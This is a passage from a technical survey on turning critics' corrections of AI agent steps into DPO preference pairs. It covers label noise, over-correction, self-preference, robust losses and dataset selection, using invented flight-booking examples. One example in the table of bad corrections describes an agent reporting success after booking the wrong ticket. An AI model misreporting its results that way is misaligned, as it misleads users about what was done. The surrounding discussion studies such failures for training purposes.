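Brevity can be a sensible goal if the pairs isolate it. In *Think Less, Locally*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and looked for points where the model kept deliberating over something it had already established. They sampled eight continuations from each point and chose the shortest one that reached the right answer, if it saved at least 300 tokens. The rejected side was the original, longer continuation. After DPO, a seven-billion-parameter model wrote 42–45% less on five mathematics benchmarks without losing accuracy. It also wrote 23–36% less on programming problems, although it was trained only on mathematics.

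The comparison with the agent study isn't exact, because mathematics problems need no outside information. Still, both sides of each mathematics pair started from the same reasoning, so the label was about whether to stop at that point. In the agent study, the label covered the whole run. The shorter run in each pair was the better one, and no pair showed a case where another search was worthwhile.

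A critic's corrections can have the opposite bias, because repairing a step often means adding to it. After DPO on CLAIR's revisions, the student's answers on AlpacaEval 2 grew by an average of 966 characters. In the flight task, "filter for refundable fares, then sort by price" is longer than "sort by price". The student can't learn from one such pair whether the filter or the extra length made the step better.

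## Corrections that are not improvements

DPO assumes that the chosen version is better. A judge that ranks two responses has at least compared them, but in a correction pair, the critic's version is usually labeled as chosen just because the critic wrote it. Pairs in which the chosen version is no better than the rejected one are label noise.

"Better" needs a definition too. Let $Q(y)$ be the probability that the run succeeds if the agent takes step $y$ after the prefix $h_k$ and the student then finishes the task. A correction helps with the task if $Q(\tilde{y}_k) > Q(y_k)$. Here are four kinds that don't, with invented probabilities for the flight task:

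| Kind | Student's step | Critic's version | $Q$ before | $Q$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pair | Filter for refundable fares | Filter for flexible fares | 90% | 10% |
| Tie | Filter, then sort by price | Sort by price, then filter | 90% | 90% |
| Sound but not decisive | Report success after booking the wrong ticket | Report that the ticket is non-refundable | 0% | 0% |
| Beyond the student | Sort by price | Open the advanced search and choose a fare code | 10% | 10% |

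On this site, a flexible fare lets the passenger change the date but not get a refund. The critic has therefore replaced a correct step with a wrong one, and DPO will train the student to make the same mistake. A correction that is no better or worse than the original step does less harm, but training on it still makes the student more like the critic for no benefit.

The honest report is labelled correctly, because a user is better off knowing about the wrong ticket. But the pair can't teach the student to book the right one, and any method that judges steps by the final outcome will treat its two steps as tied. In the fare code example, the correction is realisable, since the student could have opened the advanced search form. But it doesn't help this student, who doesn't know the codes and then picks a wrong one, whereas a capable agent could go straight from that form to the right fares.

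*CriticGEC* (2026), which trains a model to criticise grammatical corrections of Chinese sentences, uses a similar classification: undercorrection (an error remains), overcorrection (the revision changes something that was right) and miscorrection (the revision finds the error but repairs it wrongly). Overcorrection tends to reverse the label in a preference pair, while the other two often produce a tie between two wrong steps.

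### Why a critic's errors don't average out

If a critic made its mistakes at random, more data would reduce their effect. Out of 1,000 pairs about refundable fares, 800 might favor the right filter and 200 the wrong one, and the student would still learn to prefer the right one. But a critic that takes "flexible" to mean "refundable" will do so on every site that uses the word. All of its pairs from those sites will be reversed, so collecting more of them only repeats the error. Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same critic doesn't help much either, because the same misunderstanding affects every answer.

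Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* that the errors of small models and hurried people tend to be systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning or from social biases. Finding fault where there is none and preferring its own text are two systematic tendencies that matter especially for a critic.

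### Over-correction

Asking a model to fix a program suggests that the program is broken. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested whether this affects the model's judgement. They gave five models a requirement and a program that was either correct or faulty, and asked whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a repaired program. When the models had to explain and fix, the share of correct programs they rejected was higher than with the verdict-only prompt by an average of 18.8 percentage points, with increases ranging from 3.8 to 52.0.

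The effect is much smaller in newer models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the study with six models from late 2026. Under the most detailed prompt, they rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study. Some of those programs were actually faulty. Farrag found counterexamples for 79 programs that had already passed an audit. With the labels corrected, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs when asked to explain and fix, and 3.7% when asked only for a verdict. When they correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the tests in 93.1% of reviews.

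A critic with a low error rate can still produce a lot of label noise if most of what it reads is sound. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, then at Farrag's rates the detailed prompt flags nearly all of those 10 and about five of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of the fixes replace working code. If only five of the 100 were faulty, the share would be over half. Most steps in an agent's run are also sound, and a long run is harder to judge than a short program. Many of these unnecessary fixes would be no better or worse than the original, making the pair a tie, but Farrag ran them and found that some broke the program, which would make the preference label backwards.

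Jin and Chen proposed a filter that runs the original program and the proposed fix, then uses the results to decide whether the rejection should stand. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections.

A dataset builder can also measure over-correction directly, by giving the critic error-free material. *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting professional Chinese writing, counts the edits a model makes to error-free text. One four-billion-parameter model made 0.34 edits per 100 characters of this text, compared with 0.48 in the texts with the most errors. For an agent critic, steps from successful runs could serve as the error-free material, although such runs contain some bad steps too.

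Over-correction can lower an agent's success rate even when the critic predicts failure very well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to watch an agent and predict whether its run would fail. On unseen tasks the critic's AUROC was 0.94, meaning it scored a failing example as riskier than a succeeding one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. On a set of multi-step questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64.0% without these interventions to 38.5% at best with them. Another agent's rate fell by 2.3 points, and a third's did not fall.

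Vasudev and colleagues explain the result with some simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that the critic rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on ALFWorld, one agent failed 89% of the time, with $r$ about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and intervening helped slightly. An agent that failed half the time would have lost 22 points at the same rates.

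These interventions happened while the agent was working, and the critic wrote no corrections, so the figures don't apply to training data. The same arithmetic does apply, counting steps instead of runs. LEAP and similar methods send only failed runs to the critic, but a failed run still contains many sound steps that the critic could make worse. More specific feedback may reduce the damage. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic intervened in an agent's tool calls. On familiar tasks, the rate of false blocks was 9.4% with a generic warning and 2.9% with feedback on the specific problem. On unfamiliar tasks, it fell only from 15.9% to 13.2%.

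### Self-preference

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a language model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. Correction pairs have a version of this bias built in, because the critic's text is always on the chosen side. A critic with this bias will also approve too many of its own corrections if it is used to check them.

How common self-preference is depends on the judge and the test. On one set of difficult prompts, *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's assessment of its own answers with other judges' assessments and found differences from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated themselves. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested on tasks with images. It also found signs that judges favour models from their own family, in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models. *CAREBench*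 (2026), a child-safety benchmark whose judges also grade their own answers, found no strong pattern of self-preference among frontier models.

The evidence is therefore mixed, and all of it concerns complete answers rather than single agent steps. Using a judge from another family is an easy precaution, but it removes only the bias, not the mistakes that both models make. Catching those mistakes requires carrying out the correction and seeing what happens.

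### Critical Step Optimization

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, built a method around this test. Critical Step Optimization (CSO) keeps a correction only if the student, continuing from it, goes on to solve a task that it had failed. The student was CK-Pro-8B, an agent with eight billion parameters that had already been through SFT. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as the expert. One round goes like this:

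1. The student attempts the training tasks, and the trainer keeps only the failed runs.
2. At each step of a failed run, the expert reads the history and proposes five alternative steps.
3. A scoring model rates the student's step and each alternative from 0 to 1. The step becomes a candidate if the student's version scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
4. For each alternative above 0.65, the trainer puts it in place of the original step and lets the student continue until the task ends.
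5. The trainer compares the final answer with the known one. If it is right, the alternative becomes the chosen side of a pair, the student's original step becomes the rejected side, and the history they share is the context.
6. The student trains on these pairs with DPO, using $\beta = 0.5$, and can then begin another round with new failures.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored the steps using a written rubric. Correct code counts for 35% of the score and relevance to the task for 25%. The remaining 40% depends on how well the step builds on earlier ones, uses the available information and is explained. Self-preference could inflate the alternatives' scores because the same model wrote them, but a high score only qualifies an alternative for the rollout. The expert works from the history alone, so its alternatives are new steps rather than edits.

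Li and colleagues tested the method on GAIA-Text-103, a set of 103 research questions, and XBench-DeepSearch, 100 tasks that require long web searches. Each training method started from the same SFT model:

| Model or method | GAIA-Text-103 | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| More SFT, on the student's own successful runs | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| Whole-run pairs, as in Song and colleagues | 38.9 | 22.0 |
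| Pairs at every step, labelled by the scoring model | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| Step pairs from successful and failed runs (IPR) | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1, without training | 45.6 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without training | 62.1 | 41.0 |

CSO scored highest among the training methods on both tests. It beat the next best method by about five questions on GAIA-Text-103 and four on XBench-DeepSearch, so its ranking is less certain than its gain over SFT, which was about 14 questions on GAIA-Text-103. Almost all of that gain came from the easy and medium questions. Of the 12 hardest questions, CSO solved two and the SFT model solved one.

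The comparison that matters most for label noise removes one part of the filter at a time:

| Filter | Pairs | GAIA-Text-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and rollout | 671 | 49.5 |
| Rollout only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| Scoring only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Skipping the rollout gave the trainer six times as many pairs but produced a worse agent. Training on these unverified pairs still raised the score by 7.7 points over SFT. With the rollout in place, scoring made little difference to the result, but it reduced the number of rollouts needed. CSO used about 168 million tokens per round on top of the student's own runs, compared with 141 million for labelling every step with the scoring model and 212 million for sampling complete expert runs.

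Li and colleagues also varied who wrote each side of the pair. The usual arrangement, which pairs the expert's successful steps with the student's failed ones, scored 49.5. Pairing the expert's successes with the expert's own failures scored 46.6, and using the student's steps on both sides scored 42.7. This supports the basic design of a correction pair, in which the rejected side is a mistake the student actually made.

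The other settings mattered less. Using three alternatives per step instead of five lowered the score from 49.6 to 46.6, and using seven gave no improvement over five. Score thresholds of 0.50 and 0.60 lowered the result by one question. On the easiest 39 questions, the SFT model scored 46.2 and CSO scored 61.5. Replacing the expert lowered CSO's score to 53.8 with GPT-4.1 and to 56.4 with the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B. CSO reached its best score on those questions in the second round and held it in the third, by which time the model trained on whole-run pairs had fallen below the SFT model.

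### What a successful rollout proves

The rollout removes several kinds of bad pair. A reversed step usually leads to another failure. A correction that depends on fare codes also fails if the student can't use them, so the student, not the expert, has to finish the run. The rollout also discards the honest report in step 4, although that correction is sound.

The check also discards some good corrections. Suppose the corrected filter in step 2 raises the student's chance of success from 10% to 60%. In four rollouts out of ten, the student will still make a later mistake, such as choosing the wrong date, and the check will discard the pair.

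If a corrected step leads to success, that doesn't show that the original step would have failed again. Agents sample their steps, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Suppose that the student has a 30% chance of success from some state, and that the expert's alternatives don't change that chance. If the trainer tries five alternatives, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Any that passes enters the dataset as a verified correction, even though it is no better than the original step.

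Li and colleagues try each alternative once and report no reruns of the student's original step from the same state, which are needed as a control. The example below shows what reruns could add. Half of the candidate corrections are sound and raise the chance of success from 10% to 60%, and the other half leave it unchanged at 30%.

| Requirement | Sound corrections kept | Ties kept | Sound share of the pairs kept |
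|---|---|---|---|
| The correction succeeds once | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| It succeeds once, and the original fails two reruns | 49% | 15% | 77% |
| It succeeds twice, and the original fails two reruns | 29% | 4% | 87% |

Each extra run makes the dataset cleaner, but also smaller and more expensive. The scoring stage of CSO may already filter out some ties, because it requires the two versions' scores to differ by more than 0.2. But removing that stage lowered the result by only one point, so either few ties entered the dataset or they did little harm.

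The final answer can also be right for a bad reason. If a critic wrote the correction "book flight 17" because it knew the answer, the correction would pass every rollout. CSO's expert doesn't receive the answer, but an agent browsing the web may find it. According to the scoring prompt, copies of the GAIA dataset online often contain wrong answers, and the model should mark down any step that relies on them without checking. An outcome check would accept such a step whenever the copied answer was right.

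Luck affects the result less when the task has one step. *CriticGEC*, for example, keeps a critique only if a small model, given that critique, rewrites the sentence to match the reference exactly. A long agent run can succeed or fail for many more reasons unrelated to the correction, and many environments can't return to an earlier state for a rerun. Any practical check therefore leaves some noise, so it matters whether the training loss is robust to it.

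### What random flips do to DPO

The simplest model of label noise is a random flip. Suppose that, for some type of pair, the label is wrong with probability $e$, and that nothing in the pair shows whether it is one of the wrong ones. Write $m$ for the DPO margin in favour of the version that is truly better. The expected loss is

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1 - e$. The loss is therefore least at

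$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

With no flips the best margin is infinite, so DPO keeps pushing the two versions apart, although ever more weakly. The best margin falls to $\log 4$, or 1.39, at $e = 0.2$ and to 0.41 at $e = 0.4$. At $e = 0.5$ it is zero, because the labels carry no information. Random flips thus weaken the preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. This assumes that the student can't memorise individual pairs, but a large model trained several times on a few hundred pairs may well memorise the wrong labels.

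Two modified losses use an estimate $\varepsilon$ of the flip rate. Let $\mathcal{L}(m)$ be the ordinary DPO loss, with $m$ now the margin in the direction of the label. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m).$$

Even on a pair with a correct label, this loss is least at a finite margin, 1.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite loss instead and rescale the result:

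$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the true flip rate is $\varepsilon$, the average of this robust DPO loss over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. The wrong labels cancel out on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the three losses give a pair these weights in the gradient:

| Margin | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
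|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |

Conservative DPO raises the margin less strongly than DPO, stops at 1.39, and lowers the margin if it goes higher. Robust DPO raises the margin more strongly than DPO on every pair, including those with wrong labels, and relies on most labels being correct. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, which is nearly three times as many for a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many for 0.4.

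Robust DPO works well when the flips really are random. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward with robust DPO was 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO on clean labels. On the flipped data, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO reached 0.83.

### Why a uniform flip rate suits critics poorly

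Now suppose that a critic gets every pair wrong on sites with flexible fares and every other pair right, and that the wrong pairs make up 20% of the total. The overall flip rate is still 0.2, but it is 1 on those sites and 0 elsewhere. DPO can learn to use the right filter on most sites and the wrong one wherever "flexible" appears, because no correct pairs about flexible fares offset the wrong ones. Robust DPO pushes the student towards the mistake even harder than DPO does. Conservative DPO limits the margin in the wrong direction to 1.39, but it applies the same limit to the good corrections.

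Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, also object to a uniform rate and estimate a separate one for each pair. Their estimate depends on the length of the two responses, the probability the student assigns them, the size of their DPO rewards, and the gap between those rewards. If the estimated rate is above 0.5, the training signal for that pair reverses. This suits tired human annotators, who plausibly make more mistakes on long or difficult texts. It is less clear that the method would catch a confident critic's mistakes, since "filter for flexible fares" is as short and fluent as "filter for refundable fares".

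*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses evidence from the student itself to estimate whether each label is right. Its method, posterior label correction, treats every pair as a mixture of three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the two responses are tied. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, the method compares each pair's margin with a running average over recent pairs. A margin far above the average is evidence that the label is right, one far below it that the label is reversed, and one close to it that the responses are tied. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that shrinks the margin, in proportion to the weights of the three possibilities.

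PLC-DPO performs well on artificial noise. Cho and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in a preference dataset, trained models on it, and compared their answers to 80 questions with those of a model trained by DPO on the clean labels. PLC-DPO won 61.9% of the comparisons and robust DPO won 26.9%. When they replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data.

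The weights are only a rough guide. When 5% of the labels were swapped, the method gave 26.5% of the total weight to reversals. Some of the original labels may also have been wrong, but Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset. They also acknowledge that the margin may mislead when the student and the reference model share systematic errors.

The method could misjudge a critic's corrections in two ways. During the warm-up, the student learns the critic's consistent mistakes, so its margins soon agree with the wrong labels. And a correction that the student finds hard to learn will have a low margin, like a reversed pair, even if it is exactly what the student needs, so nothing inside the model distinguishes it from a bad correction. Another approach fits the student to a separate reward model, to handle biased data rather than randomly flipped labels.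 *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this did significantly better than DPO on biased preference data and about the same on unbiased data. But a reward model trained on the critic's labels could inherit the critic's errors.

### When the supervision is unreliable

Ye and colleagues tested what happens when systematic errors affect both SFT and DPO. In one experiment, a model with two billion parameters wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a model with seven billion learned from them through SFT. The larger model became more accurate than the smaller one. It then went through several rounds of DPO on pairs of its own answers, with another version of the small model choosing the better answer in each pair. DPO brought little or no improvement over SFT, both in this setting and in three others that covered mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following.

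The reason seems to be that $\beta$ has conflicting effects. When comparisons are unreliable, a small $\beta$ lets the student drift towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. A large $\beta$ prevents this but also prevents the large changes that would undo the errors learned during SFT. When Ye and colleagues replaced the judge with one that had access to the right answers, DPO did improve the student, and a smaller $\beta$ worked better.

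Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to repair the SFT data instead of training on them directly. Each round splits the data into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new answers for the half that it hasn't seen, and the judge compares every new answer with the old one. If the judge prefers the new answer, it replaces the old one, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round. Finally, a new student trains on the revised data from the original base model, so it doesn't carry over what an earlier student learned. The percentages of mathematics problems solved were:

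| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| DPO, new answers against the original ones | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Conservative DPO slowed the decline, and robust DPO ended slightly below ordinary DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that these losses fail because they assume errors are random. Selecting the pairs helped more than changing the loss did. After one round, DPO reached 36% when trained on the 15% of comparisons in which the judge was most confident, and 32% when trained on all of them. The gains from refinement are also modest, but they appeared with human supervision too. Refinement again improved the student more than DPO did when paid workers had one to two minutes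 to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison.

A critic that corrects agents may be far more reliable than these judges, since it is often stronger than the student and may have the answer. CSO gained 13.6 points with ordinary DPO, using labels that came from the outcome of a run. So DPO probably failed here more because of the labels than the method, and a trainer who can check corrections by rollout has less reason to avoid it. A trainer who can't could use the corrections more cautiously, as in refinement, by adding a corrected step to the SFT data only when it beats the original in a separate comparison, then training again from the base model. The comparison is essential, because performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced old answers with new ones without using the judge to compare them.

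## Imbalance and selection in the finished dataset

A dataset can mislead the student even if every label in it is right. When a user of the flight agent doesn't need a refundable ticket, sorting by price is the correct second step, so the student succeeds and the run isn't sent to the critic. The critic receives only the failed runs, in which the user did want a refundable fare, and each time it replaces the sort with a filter. A plain sort is therefore always the rejected step in the finished dataset, so the student could learn to filter for refundable fares whatever the user asked for.

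This is selection, because whether an example reaches the dataset depends on something that matters to the lesson, in this case whether the sort was correct. Imbalance means only that some kinds of example outnumber others. If nine in ten users ask about flights and one in ten about trains, a random sample of their requests is imbalanced but not affected by selection. A dataset with 100 pairs about flights and 100 about trains is balanced, but it still suffers from selection if only the easiest train journeys were included.

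The two problems need different remedies. If a kind of step ends up in a pair with probability $k$, weighting each of its pairs by $1/k$ restores the original proportions. When $k = 0$, as it is for correct steps, there are no pairs to weight, so the trainer has to collect some.

### How one task type takes over

Here are invented counts for a travel agent that attempts 1,000 tasks. The critic corrects only the failed runs.

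| Task type | Runs | Failed runs | Corrections per failed run | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a flight's status | 400 | 40 | 1 | 40 | 4% |
| Book one flight | 400 | 120 | 2 | 240 | 21% |
| Plan a trip through several cities | 200 | 140 | 6 | 840 | 75% |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | – | 1,120 | 100% |

Trip planning makes up a fifth of the runs but three quarters of the pairs, because the student fails at it more often and each failed run is longer. At the start of DPO every pair has the same weight in the gradient, 0.5, so trip planning also has three quarters of the total weight. Its share can then grow. If the margin reaches 2 on the two easier types but only 0.5 on trips, the weights are 0.12 and 0.38, and trip planning has 90% of the total. The share can also shrink, if the 840 pairs resemble each other so closely that the student soon separates them all. (These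 are shares of the weights, not of the gradient itself, which also tends to be larger for longer texts.)

The same thing happens within a task type. Because errors cluster, one misunderstanding may supply five or six pairs.

It can be sensible to train most on the tasks that the student fails most, but all the tasks share one set of weights, so a large update for trips may spoil something the student could already do. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, saw this in a software-engineering agent trained by reinforcement learning on a pool of 6,723 tasks. They split 618 test tasks into three categories: services, data and security; user-facing applications; and systems and tools. During training, gains in some categories coincided with losses in others, and the losses were not visible in the overall score. To make them visible, the researchers calculate a gap by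 subtracting the gain of the least-improved category from the overall gain. If three categories of equal size change by +8, +4 and −3 points, the overall gain is 3 and the gap is 6.

Long runs may still deserve a large share. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on sets of 10,000 expert runs, each filtered differently. Keeping only runs of at least five turns gave an average score of 19.9% on three benchmarks, compared with 18.4% for removing runs that had timed out. The advantage remained when the datasets had equal numbers of tokens. Adding more attempts at the same tasks hardly changed performance between 31,600 and 100,000 runs, but performance kept rising when a model had reworded some of the tasks to make new ones. By analogy, the sixth correction from one run is probably worth less than the first correction from another.

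### What never reaches the dataset

LEAP and CSO both correct only failed runs, so neither would produce any pairs from the 700 successful runs in the table. The student also learns nothing from the sound steps that the critic leaves unchanged in failed runs, even though approving a step may take as much computation as correcting one. An unchanged step can't form a pair, and it cancels out when it appears in the shared prefix of another pair.

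As a result, the student produced all of the rejected examples and none of the chosen ones, so the dataset often shows its habits being wrong but never shows them being right.

Length limits remove other examples. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, about 35% of the raw runs were longer than the 32,768 tokens the trainer allowed. Dropping those runs produced a better agent than truncating them, even though it left fewer examples. A single-step pair needs only the prefix and the two versions of the step, so the same limit would keep pairs from the early steps of a long run and drop pairs from the late ones.

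The critic's instructions can also skew where corrections fall in a trajectory. A critic that corrects only the earliest decisive error will produce mostly early pairs, while one that reacts to visible trouble, such as an error message, will produce late ones. If all the corrections fall in the first five steps of a 30-step trajectory, the student gets no training in choosing an action after a long history. Lauffer and colleagues found that the timing of an expert's takeover made little difference. But their expert always continued to the end of the task, so even an early takeover supplied late steps, whereas an early single-step pair supplies none.

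Length can also differ between the two sides of a pair. If the chosen step is longer in 900 pairs out of 1,000, the rule "longer is better" predicts 90% of the labels correctly without using any information about the task. Discarding pairs until the chosen step is longer in only half of them corrects this imbalance. However, a correction often has to add something, such as a filter, and matching lengths too strictly would remove the pairs the student needs to learn to include it.

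### A correctness check can also select

Checking corrections by rollout removes many bad pairs, but it also changes which situations the dataset covers. An experiment in Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), *MobileLLM-R2*, illustrates the risk. The student, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, attempted tasks that required it to call software functions over several turns. A teacher model then helped in one of four ways:

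- Token-level: the student learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions on the text the student wrote.
- One-turn: at each state the student reached, the teacher writes the next turn, which nobody executes.
- Till-end: the teacher takes over at one of the student's states and finishes the task.
- Verified till-end: the same, but the trainer keeps only continuations that are complete and reach the right outcome.

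All four started from the same 12,180 candidate runs. The table gives accuracy on the multi-turn tasks in BFCL V4, a function-calling benchmark, and on the subset of those tasks in which a function is missing.

| Supervision | Training examples | Tokens in the loss | Accuracy | Accuracy with a missing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 14.25% | 16.0% |
| Token-level | 12,180 | 35.04 million | 19.00% | 11.5% |
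| One-turn | 59,377 | 19.60 million | 24.88% | 19.5% |
| Till-end | 10,967 | 14.77 million | 30.75% | 17.0% |
| Verified till-end | 4,082 | 3.91 million | 16.50% | 6.0% |

Only 37.2% of the teacher's continuations passed the check, and training on those alone removed nearly all the benefit. Zhao, Chang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to losing the difficult states that the student needed to learn to recover from. A teacher that takes over after a bad mistake will often fail to finish the task, but its attempt may still contain a sensible response to the mistake.

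However, the check also removed nearly three quarters of the tokens in the loss. Training on a random 37.2% of the unverified continuations would have separated the effect of selection from that of having less data, but they report no such run. The remaining data was probably unrepresentative, because less data would normally leave a student close to where it started, and this one fell from 16% to 6% on tasks with a missing function (last column).

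The one-turn method is the closest to a correction, and it split long runs into many examples, turning 12,180 runs into 59,377 examples, or nearly five per run. But none of these four methods used preference pairs. Three trained the model to reproduce the teacher's text, and the fourth trained it to match the teacher's predictions, so none of them had rejected responses. In CSO, which did use pairs, the rollout check discarded most of the candidates, and training on the rest still produced a better agent.

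Other work with supervised targets found that checking them helped or did no harm. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compared training on all of a teacher's runs on command-line tasks with training on only those that passed a verifier. On one set of tasks, filtering reduced the data from 35,100 runs to 25,400 and barely changed the score (56.4 against 56.0). On a harder set, it reduced the data from 7,100 runs to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. Discarding failures may have been safer in this work because the teacher started each task from the beginning, so its failed runs contained its own mistakes rather than attempts to repair a student's.

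A trainer can look for the problem by comparing pass rates across task types and positions in the run. Suppose that in the travel example, 80% of the status pairs, 60% of the booking pairs and 25% of the trip pairs pass. That leaves 32 status pairs, 144 booking pairs and 210 trip pairs, and the trip share falls from 75% to 54%. The dataset looks better balanced, but the remaining trip pairs probably come from the easiest trips.

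### When the author gives away the label

In an ordinary correction dataset, the critic wrote every chosen side and the student wrote every rejected side. Authorship therefore predicts the label perfectly, and the student can reduce the loss by imitating the critic's style. If style alone produces a margin of 3, the loss on a pair is 0.05 and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. Anything else the pair could teach, such as the need for a filter, is then learned with only a tenth of the original weight.

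Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested how authorship affects safety training. They used 10,000 prompts and six models with seven or eight billion parameters, each of which had already been through SFT on general and safety data. They then applied DPO to pairs from different sources and measured how often 100 harmful requests drew a fully harmful answer. Lower is better:

| Chosen side | Rejected side | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
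|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer | The student's answer | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| A larger model's answer | The student's answer | 50% | 62% | 68% |
| Best answer from 11 models | Worst answer from 11 models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| Best of the student's answers | Worst of the student's answers | 16% | 3% | 29% |

In the last two rows, a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The student's own answers produced the safest model in all six cases. But when Wang and colleagues built pairs in the same ways for general tasks, the source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on knowledge and common sense, so a trainer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

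The training loss wasn't a useful guide either. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o, the loss dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the student models had learned superficial differences. Pairs of moderate difficulty produced the safest models. Pairs that were very hard to separate did worse, perhaps because the two responses hardly differed in safety.

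They also tried to find the superficial difference, using pairs that each contained a human-chosen answer and the student's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before any changes, 49% after they matched the lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they matched how relevant the answers were to the prompt. An author's style probably involves many small features, so it is difficult to remove by editing one of them.

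The rows of the table differ in more than authorship. In the first two, nobody checked that the chosen answer was safer. The students had already had safety training, so some pairs may have contained two safe answers, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of refusals can make a model refuse less. The bottom two rows are a fairer comparison because a reward model labelled both. There, the student's own answers had an advantage of 14, 2 and 10 points, which is much smaller than the gap from the first row and uncertain with only 100 requests.

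The opposite symptom can also occur. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small language model, reports that human-written refusals on the chosen side made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities. The model had assigned those refusals very low probability. The developers instead used a system prompt to make the model write its own refusals, which worked without these side effects. In both studies, the problem occurred when the chosen text was unlike the student's own output.

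*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) connects this to the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses under the untrained student, which a trainer can measure in advance. On mathematics problems, DPO helped most students more than SFT on the same correct answers, but it did worse than SFT for the students that assigned those answers the lowest likelihood. A round of SFT before DPO helped those students.

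Corrections are partly protected against this because they keep some of the student's text. For example, CLAIR's edits made better pairs than fresh answers from the same strong model, the "Stronger Preferred" baseline. Author and label also matched perfectly in CSO's best pairs, so such a match does not always ruin training.

### Who should write the rejected side

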